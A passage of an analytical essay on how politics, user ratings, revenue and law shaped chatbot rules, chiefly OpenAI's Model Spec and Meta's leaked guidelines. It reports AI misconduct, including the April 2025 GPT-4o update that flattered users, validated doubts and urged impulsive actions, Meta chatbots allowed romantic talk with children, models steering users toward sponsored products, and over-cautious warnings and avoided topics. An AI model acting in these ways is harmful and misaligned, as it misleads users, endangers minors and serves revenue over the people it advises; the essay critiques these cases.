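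Not every change loosened the rules. In 2024 OpenAI told the model to present the facts when a user rejected them, but to acknowledge that the user could believe whatever he wanted. The newer guidance on factual questions omits this acknowledgment. It uses "Is the Earth flat?" as its example and tells the model to emphasize the positions with the strongest scientific support. Heise's *Model Specs* suggested that a user who wanted to see the world as a disc would soon be able to, but this is true only if he asks for that perspective. The model should generally not take a stance on moral questions, but it should say clearly that genocide and slavery are wrong.

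The overlap between the texts is weaker evidence about the models themselves. OpenAI wrote in May 2024 that it had not yet used the draft in its current form for training, although parts of the draft were based on documents it had used. A rule that was already in the 2024 draft might therefore have had little effect on ChatGPT before 2025.

### The content warnings

In the same week, OpenAI removed many of the orange boxes that ChatGPT displayed when a conversation seemed to touch on its content policies. Nick Turley, who ran ChatGPT, wrote that he was "excited to roll back many unnecessary warnings", according to AiNews. He said people should be able to use the product as they saw fit, within legal and ethical limits.

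OpenAI told the news site TechCrunch that removing the warnings did not change the model's answers, but some users on X and Reddit thought ChatGPT had become more willing to discuss mental health, fictional brutality and erotica. Both could be sincere, because users who no longer see a warning may ask bolder questions and feel less rebuked by the same answer. OpenAI could also have updated the model at about the same time. Only a test comparing the model's answers before and after the change could separate these explanations.

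The warnings had annoyed people for reasons unrelated to party politics. Success, a business magazine, cites complaints on OpenAI's developer forum that ChatGPT had avoided subjects such as celebrity deaths, natural disasters and violent passages in fiction. These complaints gave OpenAI a product reason to remove the warnings, but they don't explain as well why it rewrote its rules on political opinions.

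### Later revisions of the same clauses

OpenAI revised the spec several times after February 2025 but kept this approach. By October 2025 it had added to the objectivity clause that the model should give proper cultural context when presenting less mainstream cultural, religious or political traditions. The addition probably dates from the September revision, since OpenAI said then that it had improved the section on seeking the truth in response to public input.

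That input came from a study in which members of the public ranked possible answers and a model ranked the same answers by applying the spec. OpenAI reported in August 2025 that people agreed with the model about 80% of the time. The figure may overstate public support for the text because, as OpenAI acknowledged, earlier training on human preferences had probably influenced how the model interpreted the rules. OpenAI cited the statement about fulfilling requests from any point on the opinion spectrum as an example of one open to many interpretations.

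In March 2026 OpenAI explained that a model may adjust its tone to fit the conversation, but a user or business customer can override objectivity only with an explicit instruction. The August 2026 revision clarified how a model should handle false or unsupported premises, which matters for political questions that contain an accusation. The October 2026 rewrite kept objectivity as the default, and two of its five values, honesty and human agency, largely overlap with the 2025 clauses.

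### The case that politics drove the change

Before the new edition appeared, Trump's allies Elon Musk and David Sacks, whom Trump had chosen as his AI adviser, had both accused AI companies of building political bias into their products. Conservatives had also cited ChatGPT's behavior as evidence of censorship, according to All Global News' *OpenAI Attempts to 'Uncensor' ChatGPT*. OpenAI expected to deal with the Trump administration for four years, so it had an obvious reason to show that it was listening to these complaints.

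TechCrunch suggested at the time that OpenAI might be trying to win the administration's favor. Its report, reposted as Kowatek's *OpenAI tries to ‘uncensor’ ChatGPT*, also described a wider shift in how Silicon Valley thinks about AI safety. These explanations are hard to separate, because the election may have contributed to the wider shift.

In the most cited comment, Miles Brundage, a former head of policy research at OpenAI, wrote on the day of the release that he "would not be shocked" to find some "trying to impress the new administration" in it. Tech Edition's *OpenAI moves to loosen ChatGPT restrictions* reproduces the post, which is more careful than many summaries of it. Brundage said he had not read the document in full, limited his suspicion to "timing/framing", and added that all companies now had the same incentive. He was writing about what he would expect as an informed former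 employee and did not claim to know what had happened.

### The case that it did not

OpenAI denied any political motive. TechWorld BD quotes a spokesperson citing a "long-held belief in giving users more control", but Tech Edition describes the belief as one in "open discussion". Both websites were repeating TechCrunch's reporting, so at least one of them probably altered the quotation, and its exact wording can't be relied on. The denial is weak evidence anyway, because a company that wanted to please the president would also have denied it.

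The 2024 draft is better evidence. It committed OpenAI to objectivity and to arguing any side of an issue. Joe Biden was president then, so these commitments would have won the company no favor with a Trump administration. The later text developed these ideas.

OpenAI also had advice from its pilot studies. It said that the roughly 1,000 participants had each reviewed model behavior and proposed rules, and that early results "directly informed some modifications", but it did not say which ones. The studies would help explain the disputed clauses if participants had asked for fewer refusals on political topics, but not if they had mostly commented on tone. OpenAI could settle this by publishing the relevant results with dates.

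Complaints from users also suggest commercial pressure, though some were political. TechRadar's *OpenAI just updated its 187-page rulebook* interpreted the emphasis on neutrality as a response to heated complaints about ChatGPT's answers. A company may relax a rule in the same words whether it is responding to conservative customers who dislike the rule, which is commercial pressure, or to a conservative official who dislikes it, which is political pressure.

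The length of the spec also makes a sudden response to the inauguration unlikely. OpenAI says that dozens of people have contributed text to it and that several departments approve each update. That process would be difficult to complete for such a long document in the 23 days between the inauguration and the release. But the election was 99 days before the release, which was enough time to change the emphasis of a draft already in progress or to add a section on intellectual freedom to the announcement.

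### Anticipatory compliance

OpenAI published the document in February 2025, so two later events that people sometimes cite as causes cannot have prompted it. The House Judiciary Committee wrote to AI companies about censorship in March, and Trump signed the order on "woke AI" on July 23.

OpenAI could still have acted on pressure it expected. Anticipatory compliance means giving a powerful person what he seems to want before he asks. It leaves very little evidence, because there may be no letter, meeting or threat, and the people involved may sincerely describe the change as their own idea. It can also be proper, as when a company adapts its product to a safety law expected next year. It is a concern when a company adapts because it fears punishment that an official has no right to impose.

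A later post, "Intellectual freedom by design", fits the pattern more closely. OpenAI published it on July 15, 2025, eight days before the order and six days after the Missouri letter to Microsoft. OpenAI filed the post under "Global Affairs", said that ChatGPT should be objective by default, and announced that it was developing new tests for political bias. Politicians were probably part of the intended audience. But the post described a rule that had been public since 2024 and feedback sessions that had been running for months, so anticipation might explain the timing of the post but not the policy.

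### The attribution with invented odds

A simple calculation shows why informed people can disagree about the February changes. Suppose a reader wants to know whether OpenAI would have written noticeably different clauses if Trump had lost the election. The reader starts with odds based on how companies usually behave, then multiplies them by a factor for each piece of evidence. That factor is the probability of seeing the evidence if politics shaped the clauses, divided by the probability of seeing it if politics did not. The numbers below are invented.

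| | Cautious reader | Suspicious reader |
|---|---|---|
| Starting odds that politics shaped the clauses | 1 to 3 | 1 to 2 |
| Release within weeks of the inauguration | × 2 | × 3 |
| "Intellectual freedom" as a theme | × 1.5 | × 2 |
| Similar rules in the 2024 draft | × 1/2 | × 2/3 |
| User complaints and pilot studies | × 2/3 | × 3/4 |
| OpenAI's denial | × 1 | × 1 |
| Final odds | 1 to 3 | 3 to 2 |
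| Probability | 25% | 60% |

The cautious reader concludes that politics probably did not shape the clauses, and the suspicious reader concludes that it probably did, even though none of the suspicious reader's figures is more than one and a half times the cautious reader's. Neither could show from the public record that the other's figures are unreasonable.

The method also works only if each piece of evidence adds something new. The timing and the theme may not be independent, since a company trying to impress the president would choose both together. If the theme adds nothing once the suspicious reader has counted the timing, his odds fall from 3:2 (60%) to 3:4 (about 43%).

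The odds also change with the question. Brundage suspected political influence only on the timing and framing of the release. The 2024 draft and the user complaints are weak evidence about timing or framing, so both readers can leave out these two rows. The cautious reader then reaches even odds and the suspicious reader 3 to 1. A reader can therefore consistently believe that politics influenced how OpenAI presented the document but had little to do with the rules.

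An early draft would be far more useful evidence than further argument about motives. Suppose OpenAI released one from the summer of 2024 that already treated refusal as a form of steering, and that such a draft was ten times as likely to exist if politics had not shaped the clauses as if it had. The suspicious reader's odds that politics shaped them would drop to 3 to 20, or about 13%.

### The "license to operate"

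OpenAI's stated goals complicate its denial. One of the three goals at the head of the spec is to maintain the company's "license to operate", a business term for the tolerance a company needs from the public and from officials, not a permit issued by an agency. A hostile White House could badly damage that tolerance, so a concession to the president would serve this goal, just as a response to a damaging story would.

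This purpose predates Trump's return to office. The 2024 draft listed "Reflect well on OpenAI" among the assistant's own objectives, and explained it as respecting social norms and applicable law. OpenAI has since said that the three goals are the company's and not direct instructions to the model, although they should help to resolve ambiguities in the rules. That is an improvement, because a chatbot that tries to protect its maker's reputation may give biased answers about its maker. But the people who write the rules can still consider who might be offended.

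Admitting this openly has some value, because readers of OpenAI's spec at least know that the company worries about its standing, as every large company does. But the admission weakens the reasons test, because almost any concession to a powerful critic protects a company's license to operate. The test only works if the developer has to justify the rule without relying on that goal.

### Judging a change that officials would welcome

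The February amendment can meet this stricter standard. OpenAI could tell a user who had never heard of Sacks that adults should be able to hear the arguments on a disputed question, and that a chatbot influences what they think even by declining to discuss it. People with no stake in pleasing Trump found merit in the document. For example, the blogger thezvi, who worries mainly about the dangers of advanced AI, disagreed with it in many places but praised its "refreshing honesty and clarity".

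The A.V. Club made the opposite argument, that rolling back "humanistic protections" is itself a political stance. This is partly right. Staying neutral on a question treats it as one on which reasonable people differ, and people who think it has only one decent answer will see that as taking a side. OpenAI accepted this point for genocide and slavery, which it tells the model to call wrong, but it had to draw the line somewhere. Critics can fairly argue that it chose the wrong place, but that objection concerns the rule's content and would apply equally if Trump had lost.

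It is too early to tell whether OpenAI would keep the clauses without the pressure. The company has kept objectivity as the default in every later revision, but the same president has been in office throughout. OpenAI's response to a future administration that wanted chatbots to be more protective and less neutral would be much better evidence.

No public evidence shows that a threat or an offer led to the amendment, so on what is known it passes the test of means. Sacks and Musk were free to criticize ChatGPT. Sacks's case is less simple because he was a presidential adviser, and a company may take an adviser's complaint as a warning. But a company's fear alone doesn't make a complaint coercive. There would have to be evidence that Sacks or another official had given OpenAI reason to expect punishment. If that evidence appeared, the amendment would fail on means, and also on authority, because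 no official had the power to decide how ChatGPT should discuss politics with the public.

OpenAI was more open than xAI. It published the full text, kept the old version available and gave its reasons. Joanne Jang, who worked on model behavior at OpenAI, told The Verge about the document, "We knew that it would be spicy." But if the election influenced the release, OpenAI concealed what users would most want to know. It could have said that it released the document earlier, or emphasized one section, because of the political climate. That disclosure would not have made the rules any worse.

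The clauses apply to ChatGPT users everywhere. A company may choose one standard of objectivity for its whole product, so applying the clauses worldwide is a problem only if American politics determined the standard. Users in Kenya or Brazil would then be subject to a rule that OpenAI wrote to satisfy officials in Washington.

On the public evidence, the amendment is legitimate, though there is some doubt about how candidly OpenAI explained the timing. Requiring a company to avoid every rule a president might like would be unreasonable, because a president could then block a good rule by praising it.

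A more useful test would check whether OpenAI follows the rule when the result is unwelcome to those in power. Testers could use paired prompts, such as one requesting the best case that Trump's tariffs are unlawful and another requesting the best case that they are lawful. If the model argued one side fully but was vague about the other, OpenAI would be breaking its clause against selective emphasis, and critics could cite that clause against the company.

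## Pressure from users, competitors and revenue

OpenAI's rules on controversial topics matter in a small share of conversations, but its need to keep customers and earn money from them affects nearly all of them. Users complain and cancel subscriptions, their ratings feed into training, and executives plan how the product will cover its costs. A minister who wants a rule changed needs someone at the company to edit it, but user ratings can change how a model behaves without any edit to the written rule.

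### Ratings as a training signal

OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) describes how the company trains a model after its initial training. The model writes answers to a prompt, reward signals rate them, and further training makes the higher-rated kinds of answer more likely. The signals cover whether an answer is correct, helpful, safe and in line with the Model Spec, and whether users like it. The result depends on how much weight each signal gets.

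Suppose a user asks for an opinion on a weak business plan, and training compares a candid answer with a flattering one.

| | Candid answer | Flattering answer |
|---|---|---|
| Main reward signal | 0.8 | 0.5 |
| Thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings | 0.4 | 0.9 |
| Combined score, with ratings at 20% | 0.72 | 0.58 |
| Combined score, with ratings at 50% | 0.60 | 0.70 |

A flattering answer gets the higher score once user ratings count for more than 37.5% of the total. An engineer who raises their weight may only be trying to listen to users, so the model can end up flattering people without anyone having decided that it should.

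### The April 2025 update

OpenAI began releasing an update to GPT-4o, then the main model in ChatGPT, on April 24, 2025 and finished the next day. According to VentureBeat's *OpenAI rolls back ChatGPT’s sycophancy and explains what went wrong* (2025), the new version praised almost any idea a user had, however impractical or harmful. AI researchers call this behavior sycophancy. OpenAI said the model also validated doubts, fueled anger and urged impulsive actions.

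The update added thumbs-up and thumbs-down data as an extra reward signal. The Decoder's *OpenAI rolls back ChatGPT model update after complaints about tone* (2025) reports that OpenAI first blamed the weight it had given to users' immediate approval. In a longer, more cautious explanation on May 2, OpenAI said it had also changed how the model handled memory and recent data, and that each change had looked beneficial separately. It thought that together the changes had weakened the main reward signal, which had been holding flattery in check. The ratings probably contributed, but OpenAI published no test showing how much.

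Users also influenced the decision to release the update. OpenAI had tried it on a small number of them, who seemed to like it, and the automated evaluations looked good too. Some expert testers said the model's behavior felt slightly off, but OpenAI had no evaluation for sycophancy that could have confirmed this. It released the update based on the users' response, a decision it later called "the wrong call".

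Other users then helped undo the change. By Sunday, April 27, engineers had enough evidence to act, and late that night they edited the system prompt, which removed much of the problem. On Monday they began restoring the earlier version of ChatGPT, which took about a day.

A reader comparing editions of the Model Spec would have seen none of this. The February 2025 edition already discouraged sycophancy, and The Decoder had quoted OpenAI as wanting a model more like "a firm sounding board" than a sponge that hands out praise.

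Most of the later changes were to OpenAI's procedures. The company promised to treat behavior or personality problems as grounds for blocking a launch, even if its metrics looked good, and to add sycophancy tests to its pre-launch checks. It had not announced the April update in advance, and it conceded that it had given too little information in its release notes. It also promised to explain even subtle changes from then on.

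OpenAI later changed the spec on related points. The October 2025 edition, published six months after the rollback, discourages the model from isolating users or making them emotionally dependent on it. In March 2026 OpenAI explained that the model's duty to be warm does not extend to white lies, which could amount to sycophancy. In October 2026 the company was still adjusting free ChatGPT to flatter people less.

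### The withdrawal and return of GPT-4o

When OpenAI released GPT-5 on August 7, 2025, it removed GPT-4o from ChatGPT's menu. Many users objected on Reddit and X and demanded the older model back. Some had built work routines around it, others described it as a companion they had lost, and some said they had canceled their subscriptions. Within about a day Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, promised to restore it for paying subscribers, and the company soon did.

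About a week after the launch, OpenAI also made GPT-5 warmer because users had found it too formal. The company described small touches, such as telling users they had asked a good question, and reported no increase in sycophancy in its internal tests. GPT-5.1, released in November, was warmer by default and offered a choice of personalities, including friendly, efficient and cynical.

OpenAI did not have to amend the Model Spec for this, since the spec does not cover which models the company offers. GPT-4o's second removal was also a product decision. OpenAI announced it in January 2026, two weeks in advance, and said that only 0.1% of users still chose the model on a given day, though that could be several hundred thousand people.

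The protesters had at least two complaints, and OpenAI could accept one without accepting the other. Removing a tool overnight disrupts people's work whatever the tool is like, so there is good reason to give notice. The company seems to have learned this. On November 10, 2026, it gave a month's notice that it would retire ChatGPT's older voice modes, even though nearly all voice users had already moved to the new one, according to OpenAI's *Release notes* (2026).

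The second complaint was that GPT-5 felt cold. This is harder to assess, because users may miss either harmless warmth or the uncritical agreement that sometimes comes with it. OpenAI tested for this difference but published only a summary of the results.

### The plan for adult content

Customers wanted ChatGPT to write erotica months before OpenAI agreed to allow it. TechYes' *OpenAI is rethinking how AI models handle controversial topics* reports that users and developers were already asking for a "grown-up mode" when the February 2025 spec came out. On October 14, 2025, Altman announced on X that OpenAI would allow erotica for verified adults in December. In the same post, he promised a ChatGPT with a personality closer to what people had liked about GPT-4o.

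OpenAI's chief executive announced the plan on X before the company changed its written rule. The edition of the spec that OpenAI published 13 days later still restricted erotica outside limited contexts, so for a while the rules did not match the announced plan. Staff who review changes to the spec may already have approved the plan. If they had not, they would have been reviewing a change that their boss had already promised to the public.

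OpenAI missed the December date and moved the launch to early 2026. In March the Financial Times reported that OpenAI had shelved the feature indefinitely, after concerns among staff and investors. The feature still appears to be shelved.

Commercial pressure pushed both for and against the feature. Paying adults wanted it, and xAI had been selling flirtatious companion characters since July 2025. But investors had reason to fear a scandal, especially if the age check let minors in. No public evidence shows which of these pressures mattered most to Altman in October or to the company in March.

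### Advertising and the promise of independent answers

Platformer observed that by the end of 2025 OpenAI had become a fairly normal company, with a conventional for-profit arm and a new chief revenue officer. Advertising was a normal next step, and on February 9, 2026, OpenAI began testing ads in the United States with adults on its free plan and on Go, its cheapest paid plan (OpenAI, 2026). The more expensive plans have no ads. Within six weeks, the test was reportedly bringing in revenue at a rate of about $100 million a year (*Just Ask for a Table*, 2026).

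The ads appear below ChatGPT's answers. OpenAI tells users that ads run on systems separate from the chat model and that advertisers cannot "shape, rank, or alter" its responses. But it tells advertisers that the ad system considers the context and intent of the current conversation and, if the user allows personalization, their wider use of ChatGPT. *Generative AI Advertising as a Problem of Trustworthy Commercial Intervention* (2026) found a similar pattern of labeled, visually separate ads in the official documentation of other assistants. It found no documented service that openly auctions space inside the generated text.

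The Model Spec had a rule about revenue before the first ad appeared. The "No other objectives" section of the October 2025 edition tells the model not to pursue revenue or extra sales for OpenAI as a goal of its own. The section also contains a company commitment, which OpenAI summarized in March 2026 as an intention to optimize answers for the user's benefit "and not revenue or non-beneficial time-on-site". OpenAI rewrote the whole document in October 2026, so the new edition is the one to quote when holding the company to this commitment.

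"Non-beneficial" is open to interpretation. A lonely man who chats for three hours may have benefited from the companionship or put off calling a friend, and OpenAI decides which of these outcomes it is optimizing for. The commitment also applies to the content of answers, so an ad below an answer does not break it.

Separating advertisers from the model does not remove the incentive to shape its answers for revenue. OpenAI might, for example, test two versions of a model and find that the second tends to end its answers with a question that keeps people talking, which leaves more room for ads. If managers choose that version because it earns more, revenue has shaped the answers even though no advertiser touched them. This is plausible because OpenAI has said that its trials of new models measure usage patterns as well as ratings. Users therefore depend on which results managers consider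 when they decide whether to launch a model.

The NYU Stern Center for Business and Human Rights' *OpenAI's New Business Model* asks how people could trust answers from a model trained to earn advertising revenue. OpenAI denies that it trains ChatGPT that way, but its *A business that scales with the value of intelligence* says that relevant options have real value when people are close to a decision, and that monetization "should feel native to the experience". An ad that feels native is harder to distinguish from the answer above it. *Monetizing Intelligence* (2026) notes that users can fail to recognize sponsored recommendations inside chatbot responses even when the chatbot discloses them.

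Experiments show that models will favor a sponsor if the operator asks. Wu and colleagues gently steered 23 models toward sponsored flights costing about twice as much, and most of the models recommended them. Users can defend themselves fairly easily, at least for now. In *Just Ask for a Table*, which builds on this work, the strongest countermeasure was a short addition to the user's request. It cut sponsored recommendations by a factor of 47 on average across ten open-source models, and to zero in two OpenAI models. But users have to suspect the steering before they would think to counter it.

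There is little evidence that ChatGPT pushes users to buy things. In *ChatGPT Can't Sell (And That's Probably a Good Thing)*, Tannenbaum (2026) searched answers by OpenAI's GPT-5.4 to 383 purchase-related prompts for phrases that push a sale, such as "book a demo". These phrases appeared in no answers to requests for a recommendation, 0.21% of answers about prices and comparisons, and 9.52% of answers to prompts that themselves mentioned buying or booking. The rates for Google's Gemini were slightly higher in the last two groups. The study is weak evidence, because Tannenbaum's company tracks how its customers' brands appear in AI answers, the prompts came from that business, and a word search cannot detect a subtle preference for one brand.

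A better test would be to ask the same shopping questions from an account with ads and one without, and count how often the chatbot recommends an advertiser's product in each. The tester would have to confirm that both accounts use the same model, because OpenAI sometimes updates only the free version. The tester could also ask the questions before and after a brand starts advertising, and compare any change with that for similar brands that do not advertise.

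OpenAI's commercial interest now extends beyond ads. OpenAI says that in November 2026 it introduced ChatGPT Wallet, which lets ChatGPT make purchases that the user approves, and a Business Hub where merchants can connect a feed of their products. The promises about ads refer to advertisers, so they may not cover every merchant who supplies a product feed. OpenAI could easily fix this by extending them to every business that pays it or supplies it with product data.

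### Whether customers' demands are good feedback

Some people think customers should have a large say in the rules. Customers know what they use a chatbot for, and a company that ignored them would have to guess. Their complaints ended the April update within days, after the company's evaluations had missed the problem. An adult who wants erotica or a cheerful tone can reasonably object to a policy team in San Francisco deciding that it is bad for him. Companies also have to listen to customers who can leave, a pressure that some regulators don't face.

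Others point out that users can reward behavior that harms them. People enjoy being told they are right, and a model trained on their approval will tell them so more often. OpenAI accepted part of this when it wrote that user feedback can favor more agreeable responses. Competition makes the pressure to flatter harder to resist, because a company whose model is honest about a bad novel may lose the novelist to a company whose model praises it.

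User ratings are more reliable when users can see the consequences of an answer before they rate it. If ChatGPT writes code that crashes, the user finds out the same afternoon, and their thumbs-down is excellent evidence that the answer was bad. If it tells them to quit their job for a hopeless business, they may give it a thumbs-up and learn a year later that the advice was bad. Ratings of sycophantic answers are especially unreliable, because the flattery that misleads users also makes them rate the answer highly.

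This suggests relying on immediate ratings for speed, clarity and tone, where they are good evidence. For advice on health, money and relationships, a developer would learn more by asking the same users some weeks later whether it had served them well. A preference for the warmer model should count for much more if users still hold it after seeing the results than if they only clicked a thumbs-up right after the response.

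Advertising also raises the question of what users would accept if they knew the drawbacks. *Monetizing Intelligence* models a platform that redesigns the plans it offers when a regulator caps its ads. A tighter cap leaves fewer ads to spoil the answers but also reduces the revenue that pays for good ones. Banning ads is therefore not automatically best for free users. They might sensibly accept labeled ads in return for a better model, but they cannot agree to a hidden influence on the answers.

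### Applying the five tests

Executives who plan for revenue through the company's ordinary channels are insiders, so some of this pressure doesn't meet the definition used here. But the money behind it comes from outside the company, and the tests are still useful.

Commercial pressure is usually applied by legitimate means, since users are free to cancel and competitors can build a better product without threatening anyone. Advertisers are also free to leave, although there is no good evidence that their leaving X changed Grok's rules. An exception would be a cloud supplier that threatened to break its contract unless a model praised its products.

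Customers have a legitimate say in how ChatGPT talks to them, but much less in how it talks to other people. The April update failed because ratings from some users changed the default for everybody. OpenAI came close to acknowledging this in *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o* when it conceded that "a single default can't capture every preference" of 500 million weekly users. Letting users choose a personality was a good remedy for this problem, since someone who wants a cheerful chatbot can now have one without imposing it on others. But a preset still should not permit false reassurance, because that could mislead the person who chose it.

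The reasons test needs care because a complaint can itself be a reason. When a thousand users report that a model invents citations, the developer learns something true about the model, and if they threaten to cancel, it also learns how much revenue it could lose by ignoring them. To separate the two, the developer can ask whether it would make the same change if the complaints came from users who couldn't leave. Restoring GPT-4o mostly passes, since people whose work was disrupted had a good claim to more time. But free users lost the same model and did not get it back, so subscription revenue or the cost of running the model probably decided who benefited.

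The April update fails because OpenAI's spec discouraged flattery and so could not have justified it. The rollback passes easily. OpenAI could defend its plan for adult content by citing the freedom of adults, and the delay by citing an unreliable age check, but it is less clear that the company would have shelved the plan if investors had not been nervous. Advertising passes if managers really do ignore ad revenue when choosing between models.

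Outsiders cannot check that last condition, so openness is the most important test for revenue pressure. They learned about the thumbs-up signal only because the update went badly enough to need an explanation. A commenter on thezvi's review of the February 2025 spec worried that OpenAI could one day keep its real spec secret, or give models it uses internally a different one that puts shareholders first. There is no evidence that it has done either. But the reward signals are already largely secret, and they can favor revenue even without a secret spec.

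OpenAI could publish a list of the signals it uses in training and announce when it adds one, without revealing their exact weights. It could also state that advertising revenue plays no part in its launch decisions and let an outside auditor inspect the records. Neither step would be much of a concession, since the company already promises independent answers.

### People with no subscription to cancel

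Market pressure reflects the preferences of people who use the product, especially those who pay. Users who rate answers have more influence than those who don't, and people who quit because they disliked the product no longer give ratings.

Many people affected by a chatbot are not its customers. When the April version of GPT-4o fueled a man's anger at his wife, he could have given the answer a thumbs-up, but his wife had no way to rate it. The women whose photographs Grok altered could not stop the images by canceling a subscription, because other people were making them. A small shop that cannot afford ads may lose sales if ChatGPT starts to favor shops that can, and its owner would probably never find out why.

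A developer can partly correct for this by asking such people directly. For its next pilot study, for example, OpenAI could recruit people who do not use ChatGPT. It could also offer a complaints channel that does not require an account, and count reports of harm to third parties when deciding whether to keep a popular update. Otherwise these people have to rely on reporters, courts and legislators.

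## Changes required by law, from child safety to political content

A law can protect people who don't pay for a product, because the company must obey it even if its customers like the product as it is. A state can also use the law to keep a chatbot from discussing a massacre. In both cases, the state publishes a rule, sets a penalty for breaking it and leaves the company to write the instructions for its model. California has done this to protect children, and China to control political content.

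### Meta's rules on romantic chats with children

Meta made its best-known change for minors before California had any law on the subject. In August 2025 Reuters obtained "GenAI: Content Risk Standards", Meta's internal behavior specification of more than 200 pages for its chatbots on Facebook, Instagram and WhatsApp. According to TechBriefly's *Meta updates AI chatbot guidelines for child safety* (2025), it allowed a chatbot to "engage a child in conversations that are romantic or sensual". The Decoder's *Meta updates its AI chatbots to block conversations with teens* (2025) quotes an example that described an eight-year-old as a "work of art".

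Meta confirmed that the document was genuine and said it had removed the passages after Reuters asked about them, according to Global News, which republished the report. Companies seldom give such clear evidence of what caused a change. Meta also called the passages "erroneous and inconsistent with our policies", as quoted in PC Gamer's *Meta's AI rules permitted sensual chats with kids*. That explanation is less convincing, because Meta's legal, public policy and engineering staff and its chief ethicist had all approved the document and would all have had to miss the error.

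Outside pressure therefore corrected a rule that the company's ordinary procedure had allowed. The reporters' only power over Meta was to publish what they had found, and Meta could have justified the deletion to anyone. Meta did worse on openness, since the public learned from Reuters about both the old rule and its removal.

Meta did not comment on another passage, which allowed chatbots to write that Black people are "dumber than White people". Evelyn Douek, the Stanford scholar who had criticized the Missouri letters, said she was puzzled that Meta would permit this. Reuters' *Meta's AI rules have let bots hold 'sensual' chats with kids* (2025) cites her distinction between letting a user post troubling material and producing it. A chatbot's answers fall into the second category because Meta's own model writes them.

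Meta soon announced "temporary" measures, according to *Meta, OpenAI Reinforce Guardrails*. It would train its models not to flirt with minors or describe self-harm to them, and would keep minors away from custom chatbots built for sexual role play. By the end of September its guidelines also banned romantic role play in which a user of any age asks the chatbot to play a minor.

### OpenAI's rules for teenagers

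Adam Raine, a 16-year-old Californian, died by suicide in 2025 after long conversations with ChatGPT. His parents sued OpenAI that August, alleging that ChatGPT had given him information about the method he used. OpenAI denied the allegations, and by December it faced several wrongful-death suits, according to *OpenAI vows to put teen safety first on ChatGPT*. In September 2025, the Federal Trade Commission ordered seven companies, including OpenAI and Meta, to explain how they protected children who use their chatbots.

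| Date | Event | What California's chatbot law required at the time |
|---|---|---|
| August 2025 | Meta deletes the passages on romantic chats | Nothing yet |
| September 16, 2025 | OpenAI promises stricter rules for minors | Nothing yet |
| October 13, 2025 | California enacts SB 243 | Duties from January 2026 |
| December 18, 2025 | OpenAI adds Under-18 Principles to its Model Spec | Duties two weeks away |
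| September 10, 2026 | California enacts SB 1119 | Most of the new duties from July 2027 |

In September, OpenAI's Sam Altman promised that ChatGPT would stop flirting with users under 18, putting safety "ahead of privacy and freedom for teens" (Brandom, 2025, *OpenAI will apply new restrictions to ChatGPT users under 18*). California had not yet enacted SB 243, but legislators had been considering it for months, so OpenAI may partly have been anticipating the law.

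The Under-18 Principles go well beyond what California's *SB 243* (2025) required. The law covers companion chatbots, meaning those that can meet a user's social needs and sustain a relationship. If the operator knows that a user is a minor, it must disclose that the chatbot is AI and suggest a break at least every three hours. It must also take reasonable measures to keep the chatbot from producing sexually explicit images or telling the minor to engage in sexually explicit conduct. These requirements still allow a chatbot to play the role of a minor's romantic partner.

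OpenAI's principles for users aged 13 to 17 go much further than SB 243 requires, so the law cannot be their only cause. Fox News reports that with these users, the models must avoid immersive romantic role play, first-person intimacy, and sexual or violent role play even if it isn't graphic.

The state attorneys general are an even less likely cause. CDO Magazine reports that 42 of them urged technology companies to protect children better about a week before the principles appeared. The American Psychological Association had already reviewed an early draft, so OpenAI had very probably written most of the text by then. The Raine lawsuit is a more likely cause. Within weeks of it, OpenAI announced parental controls and Altman made his promise, and the principles follow the same approach.

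OpenAI's *Updating our Model Spec with teen protections* (2025) attributes the principles to developmental science and expert advice. This may be true, but the announcement doesn't mention the lawsuits, the federal inquiry or the new law that had put pressure on OpenAI to act.

### California's second law

SB 1119, known as Adam's Law after Adam Raine, replaces the parts of SB 243 that deal with minors. National Law Review's *California Enacts Companion Chatbot Child Safety Requirements* lists the conduct that operators must take reasonable measures to prevent, including simulating romantic interest in a child, claiming to be conscious, encouraging a child to rely on the chatbot for emotional support, and excessive flattery. By default, a child may use the chatbot for up to one hour at a time and two hours a day. Prosecutors can seek up to $15,000 per affected child for an intentional violation.

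OpenAI banned romantic role play with teenagers about 18 months before California will require such a ban. It also tried to influence the law. In November 2025 it published a blueprint for teen safety, which *Introducing the Teen Safety Blueprint* (OpenAI, 2025) described as "a practical starting point for policymakers". O'Leary (2026) endorsed SB 1119 in *OpenAI supports California's bill to advance youth AI safety*, ten days before the governor signed it, and pointed out that the company's principles already prohibited romance, emotional dependence and claims to be human.

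A company that helps write a law may get one that suits it. Complying with SB 1119 costs OpenAI less than it costs a rival that has no such rules. O'Leary welcomed legislators' efforts to preserve responsible uses of ChatGPT's memory. But OpenAI did not get everything it might have wanted. The law turns off lasting memory for children by default, with some exceptions from age 16, and only a parent with a linked account can change the setting. The Raines celebrated the memory provision, according to CBN's *After Teen's Death, California Passes 'Adam's Law' to Regulate AI Chatbots*.

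In CalChamber's *Coalition Letter on CA SB 1119* (2026), a group of businesses led by the California Chamber of Commerce objected to the bill's definition of harm and complained that a bill on children's safety seemed to create unclear duties toward adults. A California Assembly committee analysis of a companion bill records that a startup group thought it too expensive and a children's advocacy institute thought it too weak. CalMatters' *SB 1119* (2026) lists seven public hearings and floor sessions on SB 1119 between April and August. CBS News' *Newsom signs new laws to protect kids from social media* reports that in October 2025 Governor Newsom vetoed a stricter bill, which would have kept chatbots from minors unless companies could ensure that the models would not engage in sexual conversations or encourage self-harm.

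### The five tests applied to the rules for minors

Lawsuits and statutes both put heavy pressure on a company, but the company can contest both in court. The Raines had the right to ask a judge whether OpenAI had harmed their son, and state legislatures have long made special rules for children. Critics call California's new technology laws a "First Amendment nightmare", and a court may agree about some provisions. Those provisions would then fail the authority test, but the rest of the law could stand.

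OpenAI could easily justify most of its rules for teenagers without mentioning the lawsuits. It adopted many of them before it had to, though it might have waited longer if nobody had sued. It does less well on openness because its announcement didn't mention the pressure, but it could easily correct that.

Limiting these rules to children is the hardest part, because a company must find out who is a child before it can treat children differently. OpenAI estimates users' ages and applies the teenage rules if it is unsure, leaving adults to prove their age. At a hypothetical error rate of one in 50, six million out of 300 million adults would get rules meant for teenagers. SB 1119 lets an operator apply the children's protections to everyone instead of determining ages. An adult might then face a two-hour daily limit until the company knew that he was not a child. Legislators have good reason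 to protect children, but this does not justify limiting adults, so companies should let adults prove their age quickly and without giving up much privacy.

### China's rules on political content

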